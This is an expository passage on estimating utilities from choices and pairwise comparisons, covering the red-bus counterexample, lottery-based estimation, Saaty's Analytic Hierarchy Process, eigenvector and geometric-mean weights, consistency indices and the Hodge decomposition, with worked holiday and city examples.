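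TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* uses the standard counterexample of a red bus and a blue bus to show that the property is often too strong. Suppose half of travellers take the train and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The train and the red bus must keep their ratio of 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally attractive, so the model predicts that a third of travellers will choose each option. In reality, we would expect half to stay on the train and the rest to split between the buses.

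A matrix of pairwise choices would not reveal this problem, because each option wins half of its comparisons with each of the others whether or not the buses are near-duplicates. Utilities estimated from pairwise choices can therefore fit those choices perfectly and still fail to predict what people choose when they have more than two options. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, call the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and propose a model that allows correlated errors. The two buses can then share most of their error, so a traveller who dislikes one usually dislikes the other.

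Mazeika and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to language models in *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred and fitted Thurstone's model to the answers. The answers of larger models were more transitive and better fitted by a utility function. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell later objected that forced choices can create the appearance of a preference, because a model without one still has to pick an option.

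### Utilities from choices between lotteries

Lotteries provide a unit of utility that does not depend on the size of the errors. The earlier method, which set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, assumed that the traveller could identify the exact probability at which she was indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery over the other two. If her choices vary, we can estimate that probability from how often she chooses each option.

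Let b be the utility of Bangkok and p the chance of Cardiff in the lottery, which is also the lottery's expected utility. She chooses Bangkok with probability

1/(1 + e^−(b − p)/σ).

Suppose she chooses Bangkok half the time when p is 3/4, and 88% of the time when p is 1/2. The even split shows that b is 3/4, so the difference in utility when p is 1/2 is 1/4. A share of 88% corresponds to a difference of 2σ, so σ is 1/8. These estimates predict that she will choose Bangkok 23% of the time when p is 0.9, and asking her would test the model.

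Chen and Liu extend this approach to lotteries with many possible sums of money. They set the utility of receiving nothing to 0 and that of the largest sum to 1, then estimate σ and the utilities in between by maximum likelihood. They assume that more money is never worse, that each extra euro adds no more utility than the one before, and that utility does not rise too steeply. Only the sums that appear in the lotteries affect the likelihood, so the method can join their utilities with straight lines. Dividing the utilities by σ gives a problem that standard software can solve efficiently.

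A unique answer of this form requires at least as many independent comparisons as unknowns. The traveller's two lotteries were just enough to determine b and σ. In general, adding more sums of money describes the utility curve in finer detail but leaves fewer choices for estimating each point. Chen and Liu show that the number of comparisons must grow faster than the number of sums for the whole estimated curve to approach the true one.

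The method can also produce an extreme estimate of the error. If no allowed utility function gives the chosen lotteries a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, the best fit treats every choice as a coin toss. If one utility function explains every choice, the best fit pushes σ towards zero, so Chen and Liu set a minimum value for it. Perfectly reliable choices between lotteries still help to fix the scale, unlike those between coffees. If the traveller always chose Bangkok when p was 0.7 and never when it was 0.8, the utility of Bangkok would have to be between 0.7 and 0.8.

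Chen and Liu tested their method on a simulated decision-maker. This kind of test can show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that real people satisfy them. Many people give extra weight to certainty, contrary to expected utility theory. If the traveller does this, the method will overestimate how much she likes Bangkok, because Bangkok was always the certain option.

### How much finitely many choices can establish

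The methods so far assume a particular distribution of errors. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) ask what a researcher can learn without this assumption. Their researcher offers many different pairs from a large set of alternatives, such as all possible lotteries over some prizes, rather than repeating the same few pairs.

Chambers and colleagues begin with a person who never makes mistakes. As with Afriat's theorem, the researcher has to restrict which preferences to consider, because complete indifference would fit any choices. They prove that, under two conditions, the preferences that fit the person's choices converge on a single preference as the pairs cover more of the alternatives.

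One condition is that the preferences have no thick regions of indifference. If x is at least as good as y, some alternative very close to x must be strictly preferred to some alternative very close to y. The other condition is that the set of preferences under consideration is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of preferences in the set.

To see why the set must be closed, suppose someone likes her coffee sweeter, up to one spoonful of sugar, and the experiment never offers coffee without sugar. Her choices also fit a preference for which no sugar is as good as a full spoonful, provided that utility reaches its low point below the smallest amount offered and rises again as sugar decreases to zero. Offering smaller amounts moves the low point closer to zero but never rules out such a preference. The set of expected utility preferences avoids this problem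 if it excludes indifference between all lotteries. So does a set of preferences for more of every good, if they also satisfy a weak form of transitivity.

Chambers and colleagues then allow the person to make mistakes. They assume that she chooses the item she prefers more than half the time, and that the researcher draws the pairs at random. The researcher picks, from the preferences under consideration, the one that contradicts the fewest of her choices. Under similar conditions, this estimate converges to her true preference, even if the researcher does not know how likely each mistake was.

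A complete ranking of lotteries that follows expected utility determines the prizes' utilities up to the choice of zero and unit, so this approach can recover an interval scale for them. For bundles of ordinary goods, it recovers only an order, because it does not use how often people make mistakes to measure how strongly they prefer one bundle to another.

Even with convergence, a finite number of choices may not identify the preference exactly. Chambers and colleagues give an upper bound on how many choices are needed for a given accuracy. With three prizes and an error rate that stays safely below one half, halving the permitted error in the utilities multiplies the bound by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The bound covers the worst case, so the number needed may be far smaller, but the theorem guarantees little about a questionnaire of ordinary length.

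## Utilities from judgments of how many times better

Repeated choices are a slow way to measure the strength of a preference. The shopper who tasted three coffees made thirty choices, which were still too few to establish that she preferred A to B. A ratio judgment, such as "A is worth three times as much as B", gives the strength directly, so one judgment about each pair is enough to calculate utilities.

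The best-known method comes from the mathematician Thomas Saaty's *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (1977). For each pair, respondents say which item has more of some quality and how much more, on a scale from 1 to 9. This is the core of the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), in which people also compare criteria such as cost and size. Korhonen (2008), in *Setting “Condition of Order Preservation” Requirements for the Priority Vector Estimate*, counted 3,191 articles on the AHP since 1986.

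Respondents can give a number or choose a phrase, which the method then converts into a number. The wording has changed slightly since 1977. Bana e Costa and Vansnick, in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, list the later version:

| Number | Wording in 1977 | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Equal | Equal |
| **3** | Weak | Moderate |
| **5** | Essential or strong | Strong |
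| **7** | Demonstrated | Very strong |
| **9** | Absolute | Extreme |

Even numbers are for answers that fall between two odd-numbered ones. If a traveller strongly prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, the entry in Cardiff's row and Amsterdam's column is 5, and the entry in Amsterdam's row and Cardiff's column is 1/5.

Saaty ended his scale at 9 because psychologists had found that people can compare only about seven items at once, give or take two. That is a reason to keep the matrix small, but it doesn't imply that the best item is at most nine times as good as the worst. When items differ more widely, he suggests grouping those of similar size and using the largest item in one group as the smallest in the next, which links the groups' scales.

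### Weights from a consistent matrix

The utilities from a ratio matrix are usually called weights and usually sum to 1. They are easy to find if the matrix is consistent. In the traveller's earlier matrix of ratio judgments, Amsterdam's column contains 1, 3 and 6, Bangkok's contains 1/3, 1 and 2, and Cardiff's contains 1/6, 1/2 and 1. Dividing any of these columns by its total gives weights of 0.1 for Amsterdam, 0.3 for Bangkok and 0.6 for Cardiff.

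This works because every entry in a consistent matrix is a ratio of weights, wᵢ/wⱼ. Column j is therefore the list of weights divided by wⱼ, and dividing the column by its total cancels wⱼ.

If she had called Cardiff only four times as good as Amsterdam, Amsterdam's column would give weights of 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5, while Cardiff's would give 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57. We would then need a rule for finding a compromise between the two sets.

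### The eigenvector method

If we knew the weight of one item, each judgment about it would give us an estimate of another item's weight. For example, if Amsterdam has a weight of 0.1 and Bangkok is three times as good, Bangkok's weight should be 0.3. In general, aᵢⱼwⱼ is an estimate of wᵢ, where aᵢⱼ is the judgment of item i against item j. Each item has n such estimates, counting the comparison with itself. In a consistent matrix they are all correct, so they add up to n times the weight:

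aᵢ₁w₁ + aᵢ₂w₂ + … + aᵢₙwₙ = n wᵢ.

In an inconsistent matrix the estimates disagree, and no weights satisfy this equation for every item. Saaty therefore replaces n with another number, λ, and looks for positive weights that make each item's total equal λ times its weight. These weights form an eigenvector of the matrix, and λ is its eigenvalue. Perron proved that a matrix of positive numbers has exactly one eigenvector with positive entries, apart from changes of scale. Its eigenvalue is n if the matrix is consistent and larger if not, so Saaty also uses λ to measure inconsistency.

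A computer can find the weights by starting with equal weights, then replacing each weight with the total of its estimates and rescaling the results to sum to 1. It repeats these two steps until the weights stop changing.

Saaty defends the eigenvector method by pointing out that small changes in the judgments cause only small changes in the weights, so if a person's judgments are nearly consistent, the eigenvector will be close to the right answer. Crawford and Williams (1985), in *The Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, object that many other rules have the same property, including taking any single column of the matrix. Saaty's argument therefore shows that the eigenvector method is reasonable, but not that it is better than the alternatives.

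### The geometric mean method

The same two researchers had already proposed an alternative. Williams and Crawford (1980), in *Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, treat each judgment as the true ratio multiplied by an error. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference. If uᵢ is the logarithm of wᵢ, then

ln aᵢⱼ = uᵢ − uⱼ + error.

They choose the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Because only differences between the u's matter, we can require the u's to sum to zero. Setting the derivative with respect to uᵢ to zero then gives

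ln aᵢ₁ + ln aᵢ₂ + … + ln aᵢₙ = n uᵢ.

So uᵢ is the average of the logarithms in row i. Taking the exponential of uᵢ gives wᵢ, the geometric mean of the row, which is the nth root of the product of its entries. If the errors in the logarithms are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, these are also the maximum likelihood weights.

The two methods are closely related. Both average the estimates of each weight, but the eigenvector method uses the arithmetic mean and the other method uses the geometric mean (Kułakowski, Pustelnik and Szybowski, 2026, *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values*).

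The geometric mean method also has an interpretation that doesn't involve errors. Three judgments about three cities are one more than we need. If we leave out any one of them, the other two still connect all the cities and can't contradict each other. A set of comparisons that connects all the items with none to spare is called a spanning tree. The table shows the three spanning trees for the traveller who called Cardiff only four times as good as Amsterdam, with Amsterdam's utility set to 1:

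| Judgment left out | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cardiff against Amsterdam (4)** | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **Cardiff against Bangkok (2)** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Bangkok against Amsterdam (3)** | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Geometric mean** | 1 | 2.62 | 4.58 |

The bottom row is exactly what the geometric mean method gives. Csató and Bozóki report that this holds for any number of items, even if some comparisons are missing. The method therefore gives equal influence to every way of deriving weights from a minimal set of judgments (a spanning tree), and four items have 16 of these sets.

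### A worked example with four items

With three items, the two methods always give the same weights, as Williams and Crawford prove. We need at least four to see a difference. Bana e Costa and Vansnick use this matrix for four unnamed items, which we can take to be holidays:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 9.5 |
| **B** | 1/2.5 | 1 | 3 | 6.5 |
| **C** | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 5 |
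| **D** | 1/9.5 | 1/6.5 | 1/5 | 1 |

The geometric mean method needs only a calculator:

| | Product of row | Fourth root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 95 | 3.122 | 0.535 |
| **B** | 7.8 | 1.671 | 0.286 |
| **C** | 0.417 | 0.803 | 0.138 |
| **D** | 0.00324 | 0.239 | 0.041 |

The eigenvector method starts with weights of 0.25 each. The first round gives 0.473, 0.303, 0.183 and 0.041, and the second gives 0.530, 0.294, 0.137 and 0.039. After four rounds the weights have settled at 0.533, 0.287, 0.139 and 0.041. To check them, we add the four estimates of A's weight, which are 0.533, 0.718, 0.556 and 0.390. The sum is 2.20, which is 4.12 times 0.533, and the multiple is the same for the other three holidays.

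The weights from the two methods are much closer to each other than to the judgments:

| Ratio | Judgment | Eigenvector | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A to B** | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| **A to C** | 4 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| **A to D** | 9.5 | 13.0 | 13.1 |
| **B to C** | 3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| **B to D** | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| **C to D** | 5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Korhonen explains that such gaps arise because the matrix also contains indirect evidence about each pair. The respondent called A 2.5 times as good as B. But she also called A four times as good as C and B three times as good as C, which implies that A is only 1.33 times as good as B. Her comparisons of A and B with D imply a ratio of 1.46. The geometric mean method counts the direct judgment twice and each indirect one once, which gives 1.87.

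Kułakowski and colleagues treat the logarithms of the judgments as data in a linear regression, which also lets us estimate how uncertain the weights are. For the four holidays, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of A to B runs from about 0.8 to 4.6, a range that dwarfs the difference between the two methods. The interval is this wide because three judgments are enough to determine the weights, leaving only three more to estimate the size of the errors.

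The geometric mean still has an advantage if we reverse the question and ask how many times worse one holiday is than another. Someone who thinks A is 2.5 times as good as B should answer that B is 2.5 times as bad as A, so the weights should not change. Williams and Crawford show that the weights stay the same with the geometric mean method but can change with the eigenvector method. For the four holidays, the reversed question would give eigenvector weights of 0.536, 0.287, 0.137 and 0.041.

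The eigenvector method can also produce weights that Szádoczki and Bozóki (2024), in *Geometric interpretation of efficient weight vectors*, call inefficient, meaning that another set of weights matches every judgment at least as well and at least one judgment better. This can happen even when the judgments are almost consistent. The geometric mean method never produces inefficient weights.

Williams and Crawford also compared the methods in a simulation. They multiplied the entries of consistent matrices by random errors and tried to recover the original weights. The two methods were about equally accurate when the errors were small, and the geometric mean was more accurate when they were large. But the simulated errors matched the geometric mean method's assumption that errors multiply the true ratio, and people may make other kinds of mistakes.

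### When some comparisons are missing

A full matrix for nine items takes 36 judgments, and respondents may tire or leave early. The least-squares method still works if some judgments are missing, because we can sum the squared errors over only the pairs the person compared. According to Csató and Bozóki, the answer is unique exactly when the comparisons connect all the items, directly or through other items. The Bradley–Terry model has a stricter condition, since it needs a chain of wins in both directions between every two items. It needs this because a single win, unlike a single ratio judgment, doesn't give a finite gap between two items.

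The calculation is easy even for large matrices, because it only requires solving a system of linear equations. One application ranked 149 chess teams even though only 810 of the 11,026 possible pairs had played each other.

The eigenvector method needs an extra step to fill the gaps. One version chooses the values that minimize λ, which makes the matrix as consistent as possible. The least-squares weights also imply values for the gaps, which are the same as these for up to four items but can differ for five or more.

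A best-worst design saves effort by choosing the pairs in advance. The respondent picks the best and worst items, compares them with each other, and compares each of the other items with both. This takes 2n − 3 judgments for n items, or 15 for nine.

For the four holidays, a best-worst design would leave out only the comparison between B and C. The least-squares weights would then be 0.546, 0.243, 0.169 and 0.042. B would be 1.4 times as good as C, down from 2.1, because the direct judgment we left out was 3, while the comparisons with A and D imply ratios of 1.6 and 1.3. In this example, dropping one question changes the weights far more than switching methods does.

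Csató and Bozóki describe research on which pairs to ask about first. For matrices of up to six items, it identified the sets of comparisons of each size whose weights are closest, on average, to those from the full matrix. The best larger sets do not always contain the best smaller ones, so the suggested sequences of questions pass through as many of the best sets as possible. A respondent who stops early will then usually have answered one of the best sets of questions for the number she completed. An experiment with real respondents supported these results.

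### Saaty's tests against known answers

Saaty argued that the best case for a scale is that it reproduces results we already know. In one test, judges compared the wealth of seven countries, or more exactly how strongly each country used its wealth to gain world influence. He then compared the eigenvector weights with each country's share of the group's gross national product (GNP):

| | Weight from judgments | Share of GNP, 1972 |
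|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 0.429 | 0.413 |
| **Soviet Union** | 0.231 | 0.225 |
| **Japan** | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| **West Germany** | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| **France** | 0.053 | 0.069 |
| **United Kingdom** | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| **China** | 0.021 | 0.043 |

The weights were sometimes much more accurate than the judgments they came from. The judges rated the United States four times as wealthy as the Soviet Union, but the ratio of their weights was 1.9, close to the real ratio of 1.8. For China, the judgments were more accurate. The judges rated the United States nine times as wealthy as China, close to the real ratio of 9.7, but the ratio of their weights was about 20. Saaty used $120 billion for China's GNP, but estimates at the time ranged from $74 billion to $128 billion, and a lower figure would fit the weights better.

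In another test, two groups of people compared the brightness of four identical objects at 9, 15, 21 and 28 yards from a lamp. The light reaching each object falls with the square of its distance, so their shares of the light should be 0.61, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.06. The first group's judgments gave weights of 0.61, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.05, and the second group's gave 0.62, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.06. Saaty had similar success with the distances of six cities from Philadelphia and with the weights of five objects that people lifted by hand.

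These tests show that combining rough judgments can give accurate ratios, but they are weaker evidence for the 1-to-9 scale. Saaty compared it with 25 other scales in five applications, including the tests of wealth, brightness and distance, and found that it did best overall. So he chose the scale partly because it worked on the examples he used to support it.

We also learn less from the tests about preferences than about physical quantities. Distance, light and GNP all have a natural zero, and we can measure them in other ways to check the answers. Wedley (2017), a supporter of the method, points out in *Saaty 1977* that preferring a lighter suitcase is different from judging its weight. People can judge weight well and still have no ratio in mind when they say how much they prefer one suitcase to another. The students who compared the sizes of countries and then summer houses were much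 less consistent about the houses.

Consistent judgments can also be wrong about the ratios. The psychologist S. S. Stevens found that the ratios people perceive between sensations are often a power of the physical ratios. For loudness the power is about 0.3, so a sound with ten times the intensity seems only about twice as loud. Saaty proves that judgments distorted this way are still perfectly consistent, but yield a power of the true weights. If the true utilities of three holidays are 1, 2 and 4 and a person squares every ratio, her judgments will fit utilities of 1, 4 and 16 exactly. We could detect such a distortion in judgments of brightness with a light meter, but we can't detect it in preferences from the matrix alone.

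Saaty expected the power to be 1 when people rely on knowledge instead of their senses. The results on national wealth fit this, but they may not apply to preferences, which are neither sensations nor knowledge about GNP.

### What the verbal scale adds

A respondent who chooses a phrase has not given a ratio. Suppose the traveller says that Bangkok is moderately better than Amsterdam, Cardiff is moderately better than Bangkok, and Cardiff is strongly better than Amsterdam. Her answers seem sensible, but the standard scale converts them to 3, 3 and 5, which are inconsistent because the third number should be 3 × 3 = 9. To get a 9, she would have to call Cardiff *extremely* better than Amsterdam.

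If "moderate" meant 2 and "strong" meant 4, the same answers would be perfectly consistent. The choice of numbers also affects the weights:

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderate = 3, strong = 5** | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| **Moderate = 2, strong = 4** | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

Cardiff is about six times as good as Amsterdam on the standard scale and four times as good on the other. Both scales put the cities in the same order, so her words are much better evidence for the order than for either ratio.

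The upper limit of 9 can also force inconsistent answers, even from a person whose preferences are perfectly consistent. In the wealth test, the judges gave the United States a 4 against the Soviet Union and the Soviet Union a 7 against China. To be consistent, they would have had to give the United States a 28 against China, which the scale doesn't allow.

The scale also assumes that the phrases stand for ratios. Scheffé scored similar phrases as equal steps of difference. Crawford and Williams mention other researchers who think that many problems do not involve ratios. In their 1985 report, Crawford and Williams accept Saaty's framework and improve the calculation, but a better calculation can't show whether the answers are ratios.

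### Do preferences have a zero?

Asking for numbers instead of phrases avoids having to convert one into the other, but "three times better" still has to be measured from some zero. Suppose Amsterdam is 2 units better than staying at home and Bangkok is 4 units better. If the traveller counts from staying at home, Bangkok is twice as good as Amsterdam. If she counts from a dull holiday that is 1 unit better than staying at home, Bangkok is three times as good. Her preferences are the same in both cases. Her judgments will be consistent as long as she keeps to one zero, so we can't tell from the matrix which one she used.

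According to Wedley, Saaty assumed that a true ratio scale exists and that the comparisons reveal it. In each comparison, the lesser item is set to 1 and the respondent judges how many times more of the property the other has. This gives the scale a unit but no zero. *The role of natural zero*, a conference paper on the AHP, argues that zero separates positive from negative priorities but is not central to producing the measurements. That is true of the arithmetic, which never uses a zero, but we need one to interpret the answers.

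The problem matters most when the AHP combines several criteria. In an example from Williams and Crawford, a car buyer's judgments gave weights of 0.41 to size, 0.26 to economy, 0.24 to cost and 0.09 to status. Each car also had a weight on each criterion. The method multiplied each car's weights by those of the criteria and added the results. The top two cars scored 0.37 and 0.28. Because the method adds results across criteria, a different zero for size could change which car ranks first.

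Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, calls the resulting rankings arbitrary. He mainly objects to the assumption that people can judge the importance of the criteria without considering the options. How much cost should matter depends on how much the prices differ. If all the cars cost nearly the same, even a buyer who cares a great deal about money has little reason to let cost decide. Wedley himself accepts that removing one option and rescaling the weights can reverse the order of the others. He thinks critics paid too much attention to this because the method is about ratios, not order, but someone choosing a car mainly needs to know which one ranks first.

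Saaty did not accept such criticisms and, according to Bana e Costa and Vansnick, left his method essentially unchanged. His successful tests do not answer the objection about zero, because all the quantities in them had a zero point.

We can check the weights with lotteries, wherever the zero is. Weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 place Bangkok 40% of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and moving the zero would not change this. If the weights measure the traveller's utility, she should be indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam. If she is indifferent only when the chance of Cardiff is 75%, as in the earlier example, her ratio judgments and her choices between lotteries do not measure the same thing. We could not tell from the mismatch alone which to trust, because people who give extra weight to certainty will also choose between lotteries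 as if they liked Bangkok more than they do.

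## What an inconsistent matrix shows

Ratio judgments can be inconsistent in two ways. When the traveller called Cardiff only four times as good as Amsterdam, the sizes of her three judgments conflicted, but the judgments were still consistent with a single ranking of the cities. If she had said that Amsterdam was better than Cardiff, her judgments would have formed a cycle, and no ranking would have fit them all.

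We can count cycles by looking only at which item wins each comparison and ignoring the size of the preference. In a triad with no cycle and no ties, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with w wins beats both of the others in w(w − 1)/2 triads, so summing this over all items gives the number of triads without a cycle, and the rest are circular. For example, if four holidays have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, two of the four triads are circular. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, credit this kind of count to Kendall and Smith. The usual measures for ratio judgments instead combine cycles and inconsistent sizes in one number.

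### Two measures of inconsistency

Saaty's measure is based on how far the eigenvalue λ is above n, the number of items. The consistency index is

CI = (λ − n)/(n − 1).

To make the index easier to interpret, Saaty divides it by the average index of random matrices of the same size, with entries drawn from his scale. The result, the consistency ratio, is 0 for a consistent matrix and 1 for one as inconsistent as the average random matrix. Saaty accepts ratios up to 0.1. *Optimization models to meet the conditions of order preservation* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the random averages as 0.525 for three items, 0.882 for four and 1.452 for nine.

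Koczkodaj's index, which *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties* (2026) describes as one of the most popular measures, is calculated one triad at a time. For Cardiff and Amsterdam, the traveller's direct ratio was four and the indirect ratio was six. Dividing the smaller number by the larger and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.33. The index of a whole matrix is the highest value among its triads.

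With three items, the two indices always agree on which of two matrices is more inconsistent (Brunelli, 2018, *A survey of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*). With more items, they can differ considerably. R. W. Saaty (1987), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describes using the method to help a teenage son choose between five universities. On location, the judgments made Vanderbilt three times as good as Swarthmore and Swarthmore seven times as good as Carnegie Mellon, but Vanderbilt only four times as good as Carnegie Mellon. Koczkodaj's index for this triad is 0.81, and the triad alone would have a consistency ratio of 0.30. But the full matrix has a ratio of 0.092, which passes.

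The consistency ratio can hide a bad judgment because it depends on all the comparisons. Suppose someone compares nine holidays and is perfectly consistent except for one judgment, which is eight times too high. Her consistency ratio is only 0.04. With three holidays, the same mistake would give a ratio of 0.48. Koczkodaj's index is 0.875 in both cases.

Koczkodaj's index has the opposite weakness. It doesn't show how widespread the inconsistency is, because it would also be 0.875 if every triad were as bad as the worst one. Brunelli reports that researchers disagree about whether the worst triad should represent the whole matrix, and suggests that using two dissimilar indices may be prudent. The worst triad is at least a good place to start if we want to ask the person about her answers.

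Neither index distinguishes cycles from judgments that give a consistent order but whose sizes don't fit together. Suppose the traveller finds Cardiff strongly better than Bangkok, Bangkok strongly better than Amsterdam, and Cardiff strongly better than Amsterdam. On Saaty's scale each judgment is a 5, and the consistency ratio is 0.28, so she fails the test even though her judgments give a clear order. Someone else says Cardiff is 1.2 times as good as Bangkok, Bangkok 1.2 times as good as Amsterdam, and Amsterdam 1.2 times as good as Cardiff. His judgments form a cycle, but his ratio is 0.03 and he passes.

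### Where the 0.1 limit comes from

Bana e Costa and Vansnick trace the limit to Saaty's 1980 book, which calls a ratio of 0.10 or less "acceptable". The limit is meant to ensure that people's judgements are much more consistent than random numbers, but there is no mathematical reason to choose a tenth over a fifth or a twentieth. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) acknowledges that applying a sharp cut-off to a vague idea like "large inconsistency" is strange, but treats the limit as a well-established standard. Csató (2023), in *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method*, notes that Luis Vargas offered a statistical interpretation of the limit in 1982.

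If every judgment differs from the ratio of the fitted weights by the same factor, the matrix passes when that factor is at most about 1.4 for three items and 1.7 for nine. The limit is looser for larger matrices because random matrices of that size have a higher average index.

The limit needs adjusting when some comparisons are missing. Csató and Bozóki explain that the eigenvector method fills the gaps with whatever values make the matrix most consistent, so the usual random average would let too many matrices pass. Researchers therefore calculate new averages for random matrices with gaps. *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025) gives an example of a matrix with four items, two missing comparisons and an index of 0.0284. The matrix passes with a ratio of 0.093 when compared with random matrices that have any two comparisons missing, but fails with a ratio of 0.107 when compared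 only with those whose gaps form the same pattern.

### Separating utility from circulation

Suppose a person says that A is twice as good as B, B is twice as good as C, and C is twice as good as A. Every row of the matrix contains a 1, a 2 and a 1/2, so each item gets a weight of 1/3. Each row adds up to 3.5, so λ is 3.5. The consistency index is 0.5/2 = 0.25, and the ratio is 0.48.

Suppose that someone else calls A four times as good as B, B four times as good as C, and A twice as good as C. His answers rank A above B and B above C. But his direct and indirect ratios of A to C differ by a factor of eight, as they do in the cycle, so his matrix has the same λ and the same score on both indices as the cyclic one.

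Jiang and colleagues use a method called the Hodge decomposition that can tell these two people apart. It takes the logarithm of each judgment and splits it into a difference in utility and a part that circulates. The table does this for the second person, using logarithms to base 2, so that a ratio of 4 becomes 2 and a ratio of 1/2 becomes −1:

| | Judgment | Logarithm | Utility part | Circulating part |
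|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A against B** | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **B against C** | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **C against A** | 1/2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| **Total around the circle** | | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Differences in utility must add up to zero around a circle of comparisons, because we end at the item where we started. The logarithms here add up to 3, so no utility function can explain them completely. Jiang and colleagues call this total the curl of the triad. Dividing it evenly among the three comparisons gives the circulating part. Subtracting that part leaves differences that fit utilities of 2, 1 and 0, or weights in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1.

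For the person with the cycle, all three logarithms are 1. The utility part is zero and everything circulates.

We can compare the sizes of the two parts by squaring the numbers in each column and adding them up. For the person with the clear order, the sum is 9 for the logarithms, 6 for the utility part and 3 for the circulating part. The sums for the two parts always add up to the total, as in Pythagoras's theorem. The circulating part's share of the total, which Jiang and colleagues call the cyclicity ratio, is therefore one third for this person and 1 for the person with the cycle. Brunelli lists an equivalent measure that Jonathan Barzilai proposed in 1998.

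When every pair has been compared once, the utility part gives the same weights as the geometric mean method, since both minimise squared errors in the logarithms. The decomposition also describes what the weights leave out. For example, circulation may be confined to items of similar quality. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, food lovers may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but agree that the second group is better. We could then trust the ranking of the groups but not the ranking within them.

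Jiang and colleagues tested the method on ratings of six films by Netflix customers. Average ratings drifted over time, so they compared two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. Three ways of turning the ratings into comparisons all put *Interview with the Vampire*, *Dune* and *The Waterboy* in the bottom three places, in that order, but ordered the top three differently. In two triads, the circulation was larger than the fitted gap between a pair of films. Both times the pair was *Witness* and *October Sky*, so the decomposition identified a pair whose order depended on the method.

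If some comparisons are missing, judgments can also circulate around a longer loop without any inconsistent triad. For example, someone might arrange six holidays in a ring, compare each only with its neighbours, and prefer each to the next. Her preferences form a cycle of six, but there are no complete triads to check. The decomposition puts this kind of circulation in a separate part, called the harmonic part.

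Circulation isn't necessarily error. Jiang and colleagues point out that a person who judges items by several criteria can have cyclic preferences, as can a majority of voters. They argue that when the circulating part is large, there is no reason to think the ranking is more informative about the data than the cycles are.

### The order that contradicts the fewest comparisons

Another approach is to find the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. For the cycle of A, B and C, the order A, B, C contradicts only the preference for C over A. But B, C, A and C, A, B also contradict one preference each, so the choice among the three orders is arbitrary. The Hodge decomposition avoids this choice by giving the items equal utility, but that contradicts all three of the person's strict preferences.

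The two approaches can disagree even when there is no cycle. Suppose the traveller says that Cardiff is 1.1 times as good as Bangkok and 1.5 times as good as Amsterdam, while Bangkok is twice as good as Amsterdam. The order Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam contradicts none of her preferences. But the weights are 0.38 for Cardiff, 0.39 for Bangkok and 0.22 for Amsterdam, so Bangkok comes first. Its large lead over Amsterdam outweighs its narrow loss to Cardiff. The consistency ratio is only 0.02, so the matrix passes the usual test.

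Which answer is better depends on what her numbers mean. If they are real ratios, her comparisons with Amsterdam are evidence about Cardiff and Bangkok, and it makes sense to use them. If she only knows which city she prefers, the sizes of her numbers are mostly noise and should not override her direct choice.

Finding the order with the fewest contradictions is hard when there are many items. A computer can check every order of nine items, but twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, explain that the problem is NP-hard even when every pair has been compared, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. However, efficient algorithms can get as close to the best answer as we like. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026) shows that the problem remains hard when the comparisons come from only three people's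 rankings. By contrast, the utility part of the Hodge decomposition is easy to calculate.

The difficulty hardly matters for one person's preferences, because few people will compare every pair among more than about nine items.

### When the weights reorder the judgments

Bana e Costa and Vansnick think that weights should satisfy what they call the condition of order preservation whenever possible. If a person prefers one item to another, the preferred item should have the higher weight. If she says that A beats B by more than C beats D, the ratio of A's weight to B's should be larger than the ratio of C's to D's.

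The earlier matrix of four holidays violates the second part. The respondent called C five times as good as D, and A four times as good as C. The eigenvector weights reverse that order, making C only 3.4 times as good as D, and A 3.8 times as good as C. Weights of 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04 would have put all six ratios in the right order. But the matrix passes the usual test, with a consistency ratio of 0.05, so anyone relying on that test would have had no reason to look for better weights.

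In another of their examples, no weights can preserve the order. A person compares five items in words, and four of her judgments are:

| | Judgment | Number |
|---|---|---|
| **First against third** | Strong | 5 |
| **Second against fourth** | Moderate | 3 |
| **Third against fourth** | Moderate | 3 |
| **First against second** | Equal to moderate | 2 |

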